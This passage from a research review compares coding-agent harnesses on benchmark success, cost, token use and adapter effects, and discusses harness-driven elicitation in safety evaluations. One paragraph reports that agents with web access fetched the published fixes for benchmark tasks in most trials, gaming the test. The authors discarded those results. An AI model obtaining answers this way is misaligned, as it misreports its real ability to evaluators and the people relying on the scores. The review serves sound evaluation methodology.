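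With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This lead appeared in both runs, but it is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. OpenCode's position seems to depend on the model, but the exact size of this lead is doubtful.

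mini-SWE-agent's main weakness was that it can't shorten its history. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 hard trials in one run ended because the history no longer fit. Only three of those tasks were solved by either of the other harnesses, so better context management would have added at most about 7 points. On the larger set, it would have added at most 1.3.

### Why the same model costs more in one harness

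The table gives the average cost per trial at list prices, for the first run where the two runs have separate figures.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, other | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 | 1.03 |
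| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

In the second run with GLM-5.3-Flash, the ratio was 4.0. Over both runs with this model, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 hard trials and OpenCode 36. Each solved task cost ¥4.28 in Claude Code and ¥1.36 in OpenCode.

The cost of a trial depends on the length of the fixed text sent with every call, how fast the history grows, and the number of steps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took similar numbers of steps (88 and 80), but Claude Code sent about 75,000 input tokens per step and mini-SWE-agent about 46,000. Claude Code's longer instructions and tool descriptions account for about half of this difference. Most of the rest comes from its longer history, apparently because Claude Code resends the model's earlier reasoning. OpenCode was cheapest partly because it took fewer steps, 55 on average.

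An agent with a short prompt can still use many tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104. Mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness, used the most tokens because its history kept growing.

The amount of fixed text also depends on the software version and how the tokens are counted. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists 12,800 tokens for a later version of Claude Code, 11,400 for OpenAI's Codex, and 240 for a loop with only a command line.

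A strict token budget can create a difference in success rates where none existed. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses solved about 83% of tasks. Liu and Han recalculated the results, counting any trial that had used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. No agent ran under this budget, and an agent that knew about it might have worked differently.

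### Published fixes and faulty connections

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the correct fix is usually online. Liu and Han first ran their DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access, and 312 of 439 trials (71%) fetched the published fix. Those trials succeeded 96% of the time, against 71% for trials that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 trials. Liu and Han discarded all these results and blocked the network itself, because an agent with a command line can download a page without a web tool.

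Blocking the network can also lower a harness's score. OpenCode downloads its file-search program when an agent first uses it. Without that program, its solve rate on the hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 11 points lower, so Liu and Han installed it in advance.

Fixes can also leak without network access. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that many of their task containers still held the project's later history, including the fix. After they removed it, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8 points.

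Zheng and colleagues also showed that scores depend heavily on the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite scores from this work of 19.1% with a basic adapter and 73.4% with a full one, using the same harness and model. The current version of the work reports 19.3% and 71.2%, averaged over three runs. With the basic adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file in a strict format, and 69% of these patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark generated the patch. A poor adapter can therefore give a good harness a low score.

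*Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that operate a desktop computer. When only the format for mouse and keyboard actions changed, Qwen3.8 Flash Next's average score on 55 selected tasks fell from 81.6 to 28.9. In one task, the model put each screen coordinate in a list where the new format required a plain number, so all three of its attempts to click were invalid.

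### Small gaps in some comparisons and large ones in others

Several other comparisons from 2026 also found small differences. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues ran three models on 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another small harness. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six paired differences between harnesses was significant, at 1.7 points. Both models solved 96–98% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a difference. The weaker model, Inkling, scored 5.8 and 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses. Overall, the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

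HarnessTax, a project of the University of California, Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena, tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and Pi. According to Dickson, each pairing of model and harness attempted 60 tasks three times, and the harness changed success rates by only a few points. PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that costs differed by up to five times. A test described in imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* found a smaller range, from $0.35 to $0.70 per solved task.

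Vats and Golev compared Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks with two models. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but OpenCode appeared to use 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably due to a counting error. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's count works out to only about 750 tokens per turn, too few to hold its instructions, tool descriptions and history. The count may leave out most of the text that Goose resends with each call.

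Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used private tasks to avoid leaked solutions. On 80 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The 95% intervals ran from −10.0 to 7.5 for Claude and from −4.4 to 6.9 for GPT-5.5, so fairly large effects remain possible. Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on repository tasks and 24 points ahead on contest problems, but Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results.

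Other experiments found clearly real gaps between harnesses. Zheng and colleagues ran seven general-purpose harnesses with three models, three times each on 350 tasks. With every model, Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent last, with a gap of 10 to 24 points between them. Some harnesses can therefore be better across several models, at least when the harnesses compared are more varied than Liu and Han's three. GenericAgent was also by far the cheapest.

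In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) found even larger gaps with small models that a company can run on its own hardware. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100, with one run per pairing.

| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | AutoCodeRover | Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61 | 63 | 57 | 22 | 19 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 | 49 | 51 | 28 | 23 |
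| Devstral-Small | 44 | 54 | 22 | 31 | 27 | 17 |

In the first four harnesses, the model controls the loop. AutoCodeRover divides the work into fixed phases, and Agentless follows a fixed pipeline. These two solved fewer tasks on average, but the researchers had turned off parts of them that test patches, so this is not a fair test of fixed workflows. Control flow also can't explain the gaps between the four loops, such as SWE-agent solving 22 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 51 with GLM-4.7-Flash. Devstral-Small did best in OpenHands, whose maintainers had helped develop the model.

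With Qwen3-Coder-Next, 79 tasks were solved by at least one of the six harnesses, 16 more than OpenHands solved alone. But the six harnesses had six attempts at each task between them, so a fair comparison would give OpenHands six attempts too.

### Planning and ReAct on general questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three control flows on GAIA, a set of questions that require agents to search the web, read files and combine facts. The first was ReAct and the second was a planner followed by an executor. In the third, a planner sets subtasks, an actor carries them out and a rater reviews the work. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models three times on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty.

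The effect of the design varied significantly between models. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the experiment, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the design. On the harder questions, it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-part design. These figures exclude trials that failed because of an error in Anthropic's interface. Counting those trials as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. The error involved fetching web pages, so the excluded trials may have been on harder questions, and the true gap is probably between the two figures.

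ReAct's lower score may not come from the lack of a plan, because it also had different tools. It used a web browser, whereas the other two designs had a search tool and a text editor. The planner-executor and the three-part design had the same tools, and which of them scored higher still depended on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder questions, the planner-executor scored 86% and the three-part design 75%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the easier questions, the planner-executor scored 23%, clearly below the other two designs.

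Starace turned off built-in reasoning for all models, which departed from the study's registered plan. Having the agent write a plan may help more with reasoning off, because the model would otherwise do some of that planning in its built-in reasoning.

### Why safety evaluators care about the harness

Safety evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a long cyberattack or speed up AI research. If the harness (the software around the model) is weak, the model may fail a task that it could complete in a better one. The evaluators would then underestimate the risk, and someone else could later get the model to complete the task just by changing the harness. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation.

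In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR judged that further development would pose low risk for the threats it studied if trends held. It relied partly on extrapolating the length of tasks that models can complete, and partly on information from OpenAI, including information about elicitation. The argument would be weaker if METR's harness led it to underestimate the model's ability to complete those tasks.

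METR (2026) tested whether models perform better in commercial coding products than in its own harnesses, a simple ReAct loop and Triframe, which consults an advisor before every action. Neither Claude Code nor Codex did better, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This agrees with Liu and Han's results for mini-SWE-agent and suggests that testing a strong model in a simple harness need not underestimate its ability.

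Poor elicitation can still hide much of a model's ability. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 33% with little elicitation effort and 62% with more. Evaluators also need to know the best result a model can achieve, which an average over harnesses may hide. OpenCode's unfinished responses with Qwen3.8-27B would matter to them even if OpenCode did well with every other model. METR's check covered two models, so evaluators would need to repeat it for new ones, ideally using several harnesses and checking why trials ended.
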